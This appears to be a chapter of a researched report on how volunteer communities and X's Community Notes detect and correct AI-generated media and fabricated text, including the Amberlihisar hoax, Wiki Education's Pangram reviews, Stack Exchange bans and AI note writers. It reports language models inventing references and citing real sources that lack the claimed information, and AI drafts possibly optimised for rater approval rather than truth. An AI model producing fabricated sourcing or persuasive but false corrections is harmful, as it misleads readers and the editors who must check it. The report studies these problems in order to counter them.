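Many AI-made images from 2025 or earlier already had no flaw that an ordinary viewer could see. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort difficult images into real and AI-made. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. But they spent only about seven seconds on each image, whereas a contributor writing a note can take much longer and look for evidence elsewhere.

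Contributors may recognise AI-made material from that other evidence more often than from flaws. In one CONVEX note, a contributor compared an AI-made picture of a building with satellite images of its supposed location. A watermark can also settle the question. Sora accounted for 37.2% of the mentions of specific AI systems in the video notes, and its videos carried a watermark, so some contributors may simply have read the watermark. Flaws probably helped with some videos, but outside sources will remain useful when AI-made videos no longer have flaws.

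### The posts nobody noticed

CONVEX contains only posts that somebody noticed, which affects nearly every comparison in it. Suppose 100 AI-made videos appear on X and 20 have obvious flaws. If contributors write notes only on those 20, the other 80 won't be in the dataset. Raters will agree easily on the 20, and crowds will appear to be good at judging AI-made video.

The same selection could inflate the virality figure. If an AI-made image typically needs ten times as many views as a miscaptioned one before anyone becomes suspicious, unpopular AI-made images will rarely get a note. Those that enter the dataset will be unusually popular, even if AI-made images in general are not. The 1.56 figure therefore applies to AI-made images that people identified, and the figure for all AI-made images on X could be quite different.

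The dataset also leaves out deleted posts. Public notes make deletion more likely, so some of the crowd's clearest successes are probably missing.

The Reddit community r/RealOrAI offers a test that avoids the first of these problems. Some members post an image or video whose origin they know and challenge others to guess it. A bot later summarises the guesses and reveals the answer, so the data include fakes that fooled everyone. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, found that the community was right on 72.3% of 285 such posts and recognised 95 of the 119 AI-made ones (80%).

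These users were looking for fakes, so they were probably more alert than people scrolling through X. But members choose difficult examples, and the rules of the guessing game discourage people from posting the source. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave a reason cited an outside source such as a reverse image search, while 70.5% pointed to something visible or audible. Yet sources appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries. Elmas suggests that one person who finds the original can settle a thread, which is perhaps the best argument for relying on a crowd.

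### Would a crowd do as well with text?

The delay in noticing probably carries over to text, and may be worse there. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concluded that people generally can't tell AI-made from human-made content reliably better than chance, and that they do worse with text than with images. An image may have strange hands or shadows, but a false sentence may show no sign of a problem unless the reader already knows the subject.

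Whether raters will agree is harder to predict, because it depends on what the model made up. They could probably agree about invented quotations like the ones in the Ars Technica article, because anyone could check them against the linked source. A made-up reference with a working link is also easy to check, once someone thinks to compare its title with the title of the linked work.

People agree less about subtle factual errors. When two medical experts judged the same disputed section for Cecil and Freedman, they agreed 81% of the time on whether it contained an error, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed only 67% of the time. Ordinary raters are unlikely to do better. Raters who agree about AI-made video will therefore probably also agree about invented quotations and references, but may not agree about errors that take expertise to judge.

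### Genuine content called AI-made

As people become more alert to AI, they accuse more genuine content. The r/RealOrAI community wrongly called 55 of 166 genuine posts (33%) AI-made. Elmas found that the odds of this mistake rose by about 16% a month over the year studied. Recognition of AI-made posts appeared to improve at a similar rate, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The community may have become more suspicious of all posts without getting better at telling genuine ones from AI-made ones.

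The same error rates would be much more damaging where fakes are rare. In a feed of 950 genuine images and 50 AI-made ones, the crowd would correctly identify 40 fakes and wrongly accuse about 315 genuine images, so nearly nine in ten of its accusations would be false. The real share is probably lower, because ordinary photographs should arouse less suspicion than ones people choose for a guessing game.

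Detectors don't solve this problem. The six that Chrysidis and colleagues tested misclassified between 15% and 31% of genuine images as AI-made. The CONVEX dataset may contain similar mistakes because its labels rely partly on what note writers said. If a note writer wrongly called a genuine video AI-generated, the dataset may count it as AI-made.

A user who calls a reference fake after one failed search will often be wrong. Xu and colleagues used software to flag 2,530 citations that it couldn't match to a known work. Sixteen people spent about a month checking them by hand and confirmed that 739, or 29%, were invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) likewise found that most suspicious references in computing education papers were ordinary irregularities, such as mismatched publication details, rather than hallucinations. It also found 30 invented references, in 14 papers.

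The label "AI-made" can also mislead when it is partly true. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed an artist who described a backlash against another artist for using AI to adjust the colours in an animation. The accusation overshadowed the rest of the work, most of which a person had made.

LeeYouk describes the "liar's dividend", in which people escape accountability by saying that genuine evidence "looks like AI". As with other miscorrections, bystanders may believe the accusation even without evidence. Finding an older copy can clear a photograph that has been online for years, but someone who filmed an event this morning has no older copy and may struggle to prove that the footage is real.

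## How do volunteer communities cope with fabricated text?

Volunteer editors on Wikipedia can delete a false claim, Stack Exchange users can vote it down, and Reddit moderators can remove the post. These powers help against fabricated text, but someone has to check the text first, which takes far longer than generating it.

### The fortress that never existed

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, an article about a fictional fortress called Amberlihisar appeared on the English Wikipedia. According to the copy kept in Wikipedia's *List of hoaxes on Wikipedia/Amberlihisar*, Mehmed the Conqueror built it in Trabzon, Turkey, in 1466 as a defence against the Aq Qoyunlu. Mehmed and the Aq Qoyunlu did exist. TechSpot put the article's length at 2,000 words.

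The article passed Articles for Creation, in which experienced editors review new drafts. Nobody discovered that it was entirely fictional until December 2023, according to the page of Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup. The hoax survived for eleven months on a site anyone can correct, though one case can't show how long fabrications usually last.

Volunteers founded AI Cleanup that same December to find and check AI-written text. It now has more than 200 registered members, according to The Decoder. Its page describes other cases that a quick reader could easily miss. An article on Leninist historiography listed sources in Russian and Hungarian, all invented. Another, on a beetle species, cited real German and French articles, but the French one was about crabs.

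### Seconds to make, hours to check

A chatbot can write an article with references in seconds, but to check it, an editor has to open each source and look for the claim it is cited for. The best evidence on how much work this takes comes from *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, in which Wiki Education described its experience in January 2026. The nonprofit's programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on the English Wikipedia.

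Wiki Education's staff ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes, all created since 2022, through the AI detector Pangram. The detector flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles. Assuming ten people, which is a guess, worked full time for 20 days, each article took about nine hours. Wiki Education concluded that checking generated articles takes its staff far longer than researching and writing them would.

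Only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, had invented sources, the problem the staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds had plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources which did not contain the information. Wikipedia's editors call this failing verification. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

Citations to real sources that don't contain the claim take more work to find than invented sources. A reader can often spot a dead link with one click, but may have to read an entire source to establish that a claim is missing from it. A claim that fails this check may still be true, but the citation is a fabrication either way, because the source does not contain the claim.

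Wiki Education reviewed only the flagged articles, so nobody knows how often its other newcomers' articles would have failed the same check. People also misread sources, so the two-thirds figure shows how unreliable the flagged text was but not how much worse it was than human writing.

### How Wikipedia moved the cost

Wikipedia's editors have responded with rules that let them remove content with less checking. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia adopted a speedy-deletion rule, G15, that lets an administrator delete some AI-generated articles at once. One editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that the community had to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as people could generate it.

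The article must show that nobody reviewed the model's output before posting it. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* lists three signs:

- text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "I hope that helps!"
- references to works that don't exist
- nonsensical citations, such as ones with the wrong authors or publications

Other features of AI writing are not enough on their own to justify speedy deletion, according to Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing. This makes the rule quick to apply and hard to dispute, but it also limits what it can catch. Most of the articles that Wiki Education flagged had no fake sources, so they could not have been speedily deleted under this rule unless they had another qualifying sign.

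On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors went further and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports about AI text were overwhelming them by then. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) explained that the previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors can still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and, under separate guidance, use one for translation.

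Under the ban, an editor can object to generated text without showing that it is wrong, but still needs grounds for thinking that a model wrote it, which can be just as hard. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that some people write like a model, and that style alone does not justify sanctions. It advises editors to consider whether the text follows the site's content policies, so they often still have to check the sources.

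Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one, once they have established that the person has a history of using AI. The person must be inactive, blocked for AI use, or willing to have their edits cleaned up, unless editors agree at a noticeboard that removal is appropriate. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of ones that a model very likely wrote.

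Anyone can restore the text, but they must first review it and its sources closely. Volunteers therefore don't have to check text that nobody wants to keep, but accurate passages also stay deleted unless someone thinks they are worth checking.

Stopping people from adding the text takes even less work. Since September 2026, the English Wikipedia has shown a warning when someone pastes in text that carries a chatbot's metadata.

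### Using a detector to decide what to check

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began checking its participants' edits with Pangram almost as soon as they made them. It emailed anyone whose text triggered an alert, and staff removed flagged text from live articles. Of the 6,357 new editors that autumn, 5% had an alert on a live article. Wiki Education had expected about 25%, based on the earlier trend.

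*Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education's follow-up six months later, reports that the share of its students' text flagged by Pangram had fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. The emails and training probably helped, but the 25% figure was a projection and there was no comparison group. Some participants may also have learned to disguise generated text. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

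AI-text detectors seem to raise few false alarms on ordinary prose. Pangram, one such detector, classified all the student edits made from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release as human. It did worse on bibliographies and outlines, which contain many fragments and lists. Failing to catch model-written text may be a bigger problem. *WETBench* (2025), a test of detectors on Wikipedia text, found that models' writing resembles human writing more closely when they do realistic editing tasks than when they are simply asked for text on a topic.

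Wikipedia advises against relying solely on detectors, and Wiki Education doesn't treat an alert as proof. Wiki Education asks the person who added the text to quote the passage in the source that supports each claim. If they can, the text may go back. Many students insisted they had written the flagged text themselves, but with this approach nobody has to settle whether they did. An honest writer flagged by mistake spends some time finding the passages, while a chatbot user who can't find them has to leave the text out.

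### Voting and bans on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities, including Stack Overflow for programmers. Users can comment on answers and vote on them, and those with the most votes move to the top. The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Volunteer moderators can delete answers and suspend users.

Voting should work well when an answer is easy to test. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT recommended "git delete commit", a command that doesn't exist. Anyone who typed it would get an error message. But voters don't always test what they read. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, programmers who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones missed many errors. After ChatGPT's release, people also posted so many of its answers on Stack Overflow, often without the expertise to check them,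 that they overloaded the site's volunteers. The site soon banned such answers.

By April 2023, 18 communities in the network had announced bans. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them with 85 communities that had no ban but were similar in features such as age, questions per day and the share of questions with an answer. It tested whether activity changed more in the communities with a ban, using data from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023.

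They also ran about 230,000 answers through a detector and counted an answer as AI-written if the detector put the likelihood above 90%. By this measure, 3.6% of the answers, or about 8,300, were AI-written. The figure is rough. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human answers, more than a quarter of the 8,300 would be false alarms. Comparing communities with and without bans is more useful, because false alarms should affect both groups about equally. The groups had similar rates before the bans. Afterwards, the rate fell sharply in communities with a ban and rose slightly in the others.

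| Change after a ban | All communities | Science and technology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | +13% | Not significant | About +25% |
| Answers per question | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours | −3.3 points | Not significant | −6.7 points |

*Estimated effects of bans on AI-written answers, from Ma, He and colleagues. The 25% is a conversion from their logarithmic estimate.*

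After a ban, people asked more questions, but a smaller share got a satisfactory answer quickly. Suppose a community about cooking or languages received 100 questions a week before a ban, and 20 had an accepted answer within eight hours. After the ban, it would receive about 125 questions a week, and about 17 would have an accepted answer in that time. With another method, designed for policies that start at different times, only the effects outside science and technology remained statistically significant.

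The number of questions rose mainly in communities where people had rated ChatGPT's answers as less reliable, while quick answers fell in communities where people had rated them as more reliable. This suggests that contributors had used ChatGPT to produce acceptable answers, and that the bans removed some useful ones. Questions also became longer and more subjective after the bans, so harder questions may explain some of the delay.

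The study measured activity, not accuracy. An accepted answer satisfied the person who asked, but people often ask because they don't know the subject, and may accept a fabrication. Some of the lost answers may therefore have been wrong. Models have also improved greatly since early 2023, so a ban today would probably remove more correct answers for each fabrication it stopped.

### A detector on Stack Overflow

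Ma, Chen and colleagues tested whether a detector could help Stack Overflow enforce its ban. Their tool prompts ChatGPT with the question and measures how closely the posted answer resembles ChatGPT's. It flagged 146 of 50,000 randomly chosen answers from November 2022 to April 2024.

The researchers then chose 50 of the flagged answers and submitted an edit to each, replacing the text with a notice that it was AI-generated and might be misleading. Reviewers on the site approved 47 of the edits, and the answers disappeared. Two of the three rejected edits were to very short answers, which give a detector little text to analyze.

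The 94% approval rate measures how often reviewers agreed with the accusation, not how often it was correct. They had read the accusation before deciding, and nobody confirmed who had written the answers. A better trial would have included some answers known to be written by people, with the same notice. If reviewers had approved many of those edits too, the 94% would be very weak evidence that the accusations were correct. The trial also didn't test whether the deleted answers were wrong, since the ban applies to correct AI answers as well.

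Still, a detector can save a great deal of work by reducing 50,000 answers to 146. It is less clear how many AI-written answers it missed. It flagged only 0.3% of the answers, compared with 3.6% in the study of bans. Moderators may already have deleted most of the AI-written answers, or the detector may have missed many. The two studies also used different detectors and covered different periods and communities.

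Mistaken deletions can damage a community's trust in its moderators. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) review events on several platforms in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*. They mention Stack Exchange users who complained that moderators had wrongly deleted their answers, and they link a 2023 strike by moderators to unclear policies on AI.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow also fell, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. That leaves less to check, but it may mean that fewer knowledgeable people visit the site and notice bad answers.

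### Reddit's moderators

On Reddit, the volunteer moderators of each community set many of its rules. The moderators of r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience, where people go for expert answers, have banned AI submissions. A ban lets moderators remove a post without disproving every claim in it, but they still have to decide whether a model wrote it. Pang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Reddit's moderators struggled to maintain quality and autonomy with limited detection tools.

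More recent evidence comes mainly from users. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 users of communities such as Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu. Participants were confident they could recognise AI content and wanted stronger moderation. Their confidence may be misplaced, since even the practised members of r/RealOrAI often called genuine posts AI-made. If users report posts with similar confidence, moderators will have to handle many false accusations as well as real violations.

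Pang and colleagues also suspect that the most involved members favour the strictest rules, while people who mostly read would rather let AI and human content compete. This would make sense, because moderators and regular contributors do the cleaning up. But the sample was small and self-selected, so it can't show how common either view is on Reddit.

### What open feeds lack

These communities differ from an open feed mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Someone who writes a note on X generally has to show that a post is false or misleading, while on Wikipedia the person who adds a claim needs a source that supports it. This matters most for fabrications, which can be hard to disprove. Doubt about whether a quotation is real is a reason to remove it from Wikipedia, but on X it can leave an invented quotation standing without a note.

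Once a Wikipedia editor removes a false sentence, new readers don't see it. Deletion therefore works without persuading readers, as a reply must, or winning over raters from both sides, as a public note must. But a mistaken deletion does more damage than a mistaken correction, because it hides a true statement that the correction would leave visible. Wikipedia limits this risk by letting editors reverse many removals.

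Because Wikipedia's articles and Stack Exchange's answers stay in use for years, a late correction is more useful there than on a social feed. If ten people a day had read the Amberlihisar article, it would have misled about 3,300 people over eleven months, and deleting it would have spared another 3,300 over the next eleven. A post on X would have lost nearly all its audience long before the first eleven months were over. The deletion didn't help people who had already read the article, unless they happened to find the copy in the list of hoaxes.

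These communities also have experienced members who know what to look for. AI Cleanup's volunteers began by collecting phrases that chatbots often use, and shared what they learned. However, the project has only a few hundred volunteers, and a phrase list is of little use against text that someone has edited or that a newer model wrote.

### Where falsehoods survive

The fabrications that last longest on Wikipedia are probably claims that cite real sources that don't support them, because they look like good work. Wiki Education found this kind most often, and most of the text that Wiki Education's staff removed had seemed acceptable at first reading.

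Translations are another weak point. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported that editors restricted several contributors whom an organisation had paid to translate articles with AI. Some translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and others cited unrelated material. An editor who checks a translation may need to read both languages and the sources. The March 2026 ban doesn't remove this problem, because it allows AI-assisted translation.

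Some fabricated text survives because editors disagree about it. When Wiki Education proposed deleting several articles that it considered fully hallucinated, other editors withdrew the proposals. Older model-written text can also spread within the site. Some participants set off the detector because they had copied a section from an existing article to work on, and a model had apparently written that section.

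More people checking sources would help with all of these problems. Wiki Education is introducing an exercise in which students read the source cited for text that Pangram flagged in an earlier participant's work and look for the claim. It is also rebuilding its peer review so that students check one another's citations. These changes give some of the checking to the newcomers who add the text, though they don't make it any faster.

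## What happens when models write the corrections?

Volunteers can't check text as fast as models produce it, so some platforms now use models to check it too. On X, anyone can publicly ask a chatbot whether a post is true and get a reply within minutes. Models also draft more than half of the Community Notes that X displays, although people still decide which drafts appear by rating them.

### Asking a chatbot in public

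X users summon Grok and Perplexity's chatbot by tagging them in replies, often with a question like "is this true?" For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests made between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events.

For 100 of the posts, the researchers compared the bots' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so Grok's rate was about 85% of theirs. On posts that both bots had rated, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other called it false.

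When the researchers used versions of Grok from the developer interface, agreement with fact-checkers was higher, and not significantly below the 64.0%. So the way X had set up its public bot was probably part of the problem, along with the underlying model. Newer models may also do better than those of 2025, though Grok still got footage wrong in August 2026, as with the fire in Glasgow.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a bot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, which did not happen with Perplexity. Public Community Notes seem to avoid this partisan split, since left- and right-leaning users cut their reposts almost equally after seeing one.

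Users' choice of bot also differed by party. Those who asked Grok to check facts were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Grok's ratings don't seem to have been skewed to please its Republican users, though. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and crowds did in earlier research.

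### Few people see the answer

Grok's replies are public, but hardly anyone reads most of them. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) randomly sampled 169,137 exchanges with the bot from March to May 2025, the first months after X built it into the site. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. Tagging Grok may spare users some of the attacks people get when they write corrections themselves, but a typical reply informs only the person who asked and a few others.

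Grok's advantage is speed. Users who asked it to verify a post did so a median of six hours after publication, and Grok generally answered prompts within three minutes. The first public note on a post appeared after a median of 21 hours. If a post's remaining shares halve every five hours, as in the earlier example, about 43% of all its shares are still to come after six hours, but only 5% after 21.

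A late note can still reach far more people than a Grok reply. If a post gets 10,000 views and only 5% of them come after the note appears, the note gets 500 views, eleven times as many as the median Grok reply. The comparison would be different on a viral thread where Grok's reply attracts attention.

Bobek and colleagues also found that contributors had proposed a note on only 4.9% of the 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about. Among posts that someone had asked Grok to verify, 2.2% got a public note. Many of the others may not have needed one, since people also ask about claims that turn out to be true.

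Posts that attracted more Grok prompts were no more likely to get a public note, after the researchers controlled for differences such as topic and engagement. So there is little sign that Grok's answers either alert contributors to a post or persuade them that a note is unnecessary. But the study is observational, and the two effects could have cancelled each other out.

### How AI note writers work

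The two systems ran side by side in the spring of 2025, but X has since connected them. Questions like "@grok is this true?" now help determine which posts reach AI note writers, automated accounts that draft notes for people to rate. Community Notes admitted the first AI note writers on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* describes how they work. All six of its authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, so they were evaluating their own product.

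Anyone who meets X's requirements can run an AI writer, but it must first pass three automatic checks on 50 trial notes:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
- At least 98% must pass a test for harassment and abuse.
- Enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

None of these checks assesses whether a note is true. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes, excluding those that hardly anyone rated. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Of the 65 accounts that began the trial, 32 submitted a note for rating.

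X's own system, the Community Writer, is by far the largest. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a public note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and draft notes, and further models reject weak drafts. Another model monitors each submitted note's early ratings and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts. It submitted about 40,000 of them to raters, and about 3,600 appeared publicly.

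### Who writes the notes now

The share of Community Notes written by AI grew quickly. An early Tow Center analysis, reported in Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of public notes each day. Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (November 2025) that the account Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all public notes.

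According to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, six accounts that use the Community Writer wrote 55% of all public notes in September 2026, the latest month with figures, and more than 90% of the notes that AI writers submitted. X runs all six, which outsiders did not know until its team published the paper and the code. In May, Indicator had described the people behind the bots as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

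The discovery also weakens an argument in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the think tank R Street. R Street opposed state AI laws partly because they would burden the small developers it credited with the most productive AI writers, but it acknowledged that it could not tell who ran the accounts.

SpaceXAI's team stresses that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else and has to meet the same quotas. The rules are fair in that respect, but DiResta points out that X's engineers can use Grok and search X's posts for free, while an outsider has to pay for both.

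### Are AI notes better than human ones?

R Street analysed all notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 and found that AI notes were twice as likely as human ones to become public. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found a smaller gap in the same direction between February and May 2026. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and found the opposite. Neither paper's team works for X, though members of both have written papers with X's staff.

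| Study | Notes compared | AI notes made public | Human notes made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | All notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes except collaborative ones | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on posts that their AI writer chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |

*Share of notes that raters approved for public display.*

Much of the gap R Street reported probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers select from posts that users have already flagged, while people write about anything, including large numbers of cryptocurrency scams. On the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer selected, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, twice the rate for human notes in general. So AI writers may succeed partly because they work on posts where any decent note has a better chance than usual.

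Li and Bakker's raw figures are biased against AI notes, however. An AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. X's algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so the AI notes were at a disadvantage regardless of their quality.

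To get round this, Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Among politically neutral raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes. They conclude that people across the political spectrum rated AI notes more positively, but one version of their analysis implies an advantage of only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, compared with 0.10 among left-leaning ones. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. When the ratings differed, the AI note scored higher 54% of the time. On this evidence, people like AI notes slightly more than human ones.

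SpaceXAI reports that X's own AI writer produced 52% of June's public notes using only 22% of all ratings. It saves ratings partly by deleting notes that start badly, which makes it more efficient without improving what it writes. DiResta calculated that about 9% of its notes succeed if the deleted ones count as failures. Other leading AI writers do about as well, and some of the most prolific human writers do better.

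AI writers also correct things that don't need correcting. Among raters with reservations about a note, 36.6% said an AI note was "not needed", compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer often took jokes, satire and opinions literally. In one of R Street's examples, a note correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke.

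Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content. It had no tools for reverse image search or for reading the hidden watermarks that some AI systems add. It did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where a good source usually already exists.

### How much time does a model save?

R Street found no significant difference in how long AI and human notes took to get a verdict from raters. The median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes.

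Models save time in drafting, before rating begins. Half of the posts in X's largest feed for AI writers reached it within about three hours of publication, and a tenth within nine minutes. If a model drafted a note at three hours and raters took six more, the note would appear nine hours after the post. In the earlier example, it would prevent about 18% of the post's total sharing, compared with 8% for a note at 15 hours. But a writer needs a good record to use that feed. Beginners can use the smallest feed, where posts were typically ten hours old when they arrived.

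The number of notes that become public each day was also 86% higher in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started, according to SpaceXAI's team. If the extra notes were on posts shared as widely as other posts with notes, and no two notes were on the same post, notes would prevent about 86% more sharing in total, though both gains depend on the notes being right.

### Collaborative Notes

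In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes. When a contributor with a strong record flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, which Grok may use in a new version. The process ends when a note has gone two weeks without a change.

De and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes that Grok had written by early May, on 10,600 posts. Of the collaborative notes, 1.8% became public, far below the rates for notes written by AI writers or people alone. Collaborative notes that got a verdict also took longer to get one.

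A shortage of raters explains much of this. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version of it. SpaceXAI's team puts the effective minimum for a public note at ten ratings, so at least half of these notes had almost no chance of becoming public, whatever their quality. Each revision also counts as a new note and loses the previous version's ratings. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

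The suggestions seem to help, since final versions scored higher than first drafts. But most raters of a later version had not rated the first, so some of the improvement could come from the change in raters rather than a better note. Grok was most likely to use suggestions that criticized a note's sources, accepting 38% of them, and it used hardly any that expressed personal values.

Of the posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other kind of note. The success rate of collaborative notes may therefore be low partly because they cover difficult or obscure posts that other writers had passed over. Even a few successes on such posts give readers corrections they would not otherwise have seen.

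### Would raters notice a fluent error?

Before X shows a note publicly, at least ten or so people have usually rated it, including some who tend to disagree with each other. X tells them when a model wrote the note. Their approval makes it unlikely that the note is abusive or plainly partisan, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone opened the source or that the note is true.

The evaluations of AI notes measured whether raters liked them, not whether they were accurate. Raters praised the AI notes for good sources and neutral language, but a false note can have both. On the same posts, raters with reservations about a note called it incorrect about as often when a model wrote it (24.0%) as when a person did (22.6%). These similar rates don't establish that the notes were equally accurate, because raters may miss many errors. In the medical test described earlier, readers who were looking for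 errors in chatbots' answers caught only about a fifth of them.

X's methods could make this problem worse. The company trained one of its two versions of Grok on notes that people had found helpful, and other models then select the drafts that raters are most likely to approve. This process will favour accurate notes if raters reliably notice errors, but otherwise it will also favour errors that sound convincing.

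SpaceXAI's team cites 2024 research by Allen and colleagues, who found that 97% of the human-written notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. If the Community Writer did equally well, about 110 of its 3,600 public notes in June 2026 would still have contained some inaccuracy. Any that wrongly called a true post misleading would probably have slowed that post's spread.

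Rating also gives people only a veto, since they can't approve a note that nobody has drafted. User requests help determine which posts the AI writers see, but X chooses the model that writes most of the notes and sets the rules for discarding its drafts. Twitter originally planned for Community Notes to give the company less say over what counts as misleading.

### Are human writers leaving?

If a model usually writes a note before anyone else does, people may stop writing them. The number of people writing notes was already falling before AI writers became common. Indicator reported that the number of contributors who wrote at least one note in a month was down 8.4%, and that the programme as a whole had shrunk in 2025. Grok had started answering questions in public that March, so some people may have asked Grok instead of writing a note.

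That is only a correlation, and contributors might also have given up because so few of their notes appeared. Meanwhile, the average number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8%, although they could ask Grok questions too. Bobek and colleagues found no link between Grok prompts and public notes, which also gives no support to the idea that Grok replaced contributors, though their study looked at posts, not people.

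AI note writers don't seem to have driven people away at first. R Street counted between about 54,000 and 70,000 human notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear decline. But AI accounts wrote only 7.4% of all notes in that period, so these counts are weak evidence of what happened once those accounts dominated.

The later figures are less encouraging because they imply that the public saw at least 16% fewer human notes in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started. If X displayed 100 notes a day before then, all written by people, an 86% increase would bring the total to 186 by September 2026. X's own accounts wrote 55% of that month's public notes, which leaves about 84 a day for everyone else, including other AI writers.

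People may still be writing as many notes as before but having them passed over for an AI note that was already on the post. SpaceXAI's team found that 42% of posts with a public note had only AI notes, and suggested that people saw no need to propose an alternative. That would save effort if the AI note was good, but contributors who rarely see their notes published may eventually stop writing them.

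Losing human note writers would leave gaps. Thirty percent of posts with a public note had no AI note, and people did especially well on fast-moving topics and those that needed cultural knowledge. Every AI note also depends on human raters. People have to rate notes before they can write any, so fewer may rate if writing no longer seems worthwhile.

### When a note cites a chatbot

Some people cite Grok as evidence in their notes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes (about 35 of 1,332) linked to Grok's account on X, compared with 0.4% of notes by their AI writer. The share across all notes could be different, because these counts are small and one AI writer selected the posts.

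When a note cites Grok, raters can at least see where a claim came from. A model's role is harder to see when it finds the evidence and the note cites only that evidence. Li and Bakker's writer used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write the note. Raters could open the links but could not tell what Grok's search had missed. In the Community Writer, versions of Grok both draft the notes and judge whether they are good enough to submit.

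One mistake can look like several independent findings. Two sources that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 10% of the time if the second copies the first. After Grok wrongly placed the hospital video in Toronto, a contributor could have cited its reply in a note, and another chatbot could have found the note and repeated the claim. A bystander would then have seen three matching statements, all based on Grok's error.

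X's system has a safeguard that might have stopped such a note. When a draft note says footage is out of context, a model compares screenshots of the post and the cited source, and its instructions require an exact match. No genuine source would show the same footage in Toronto. The check is less useful for false statements in text, which have no picture to match.

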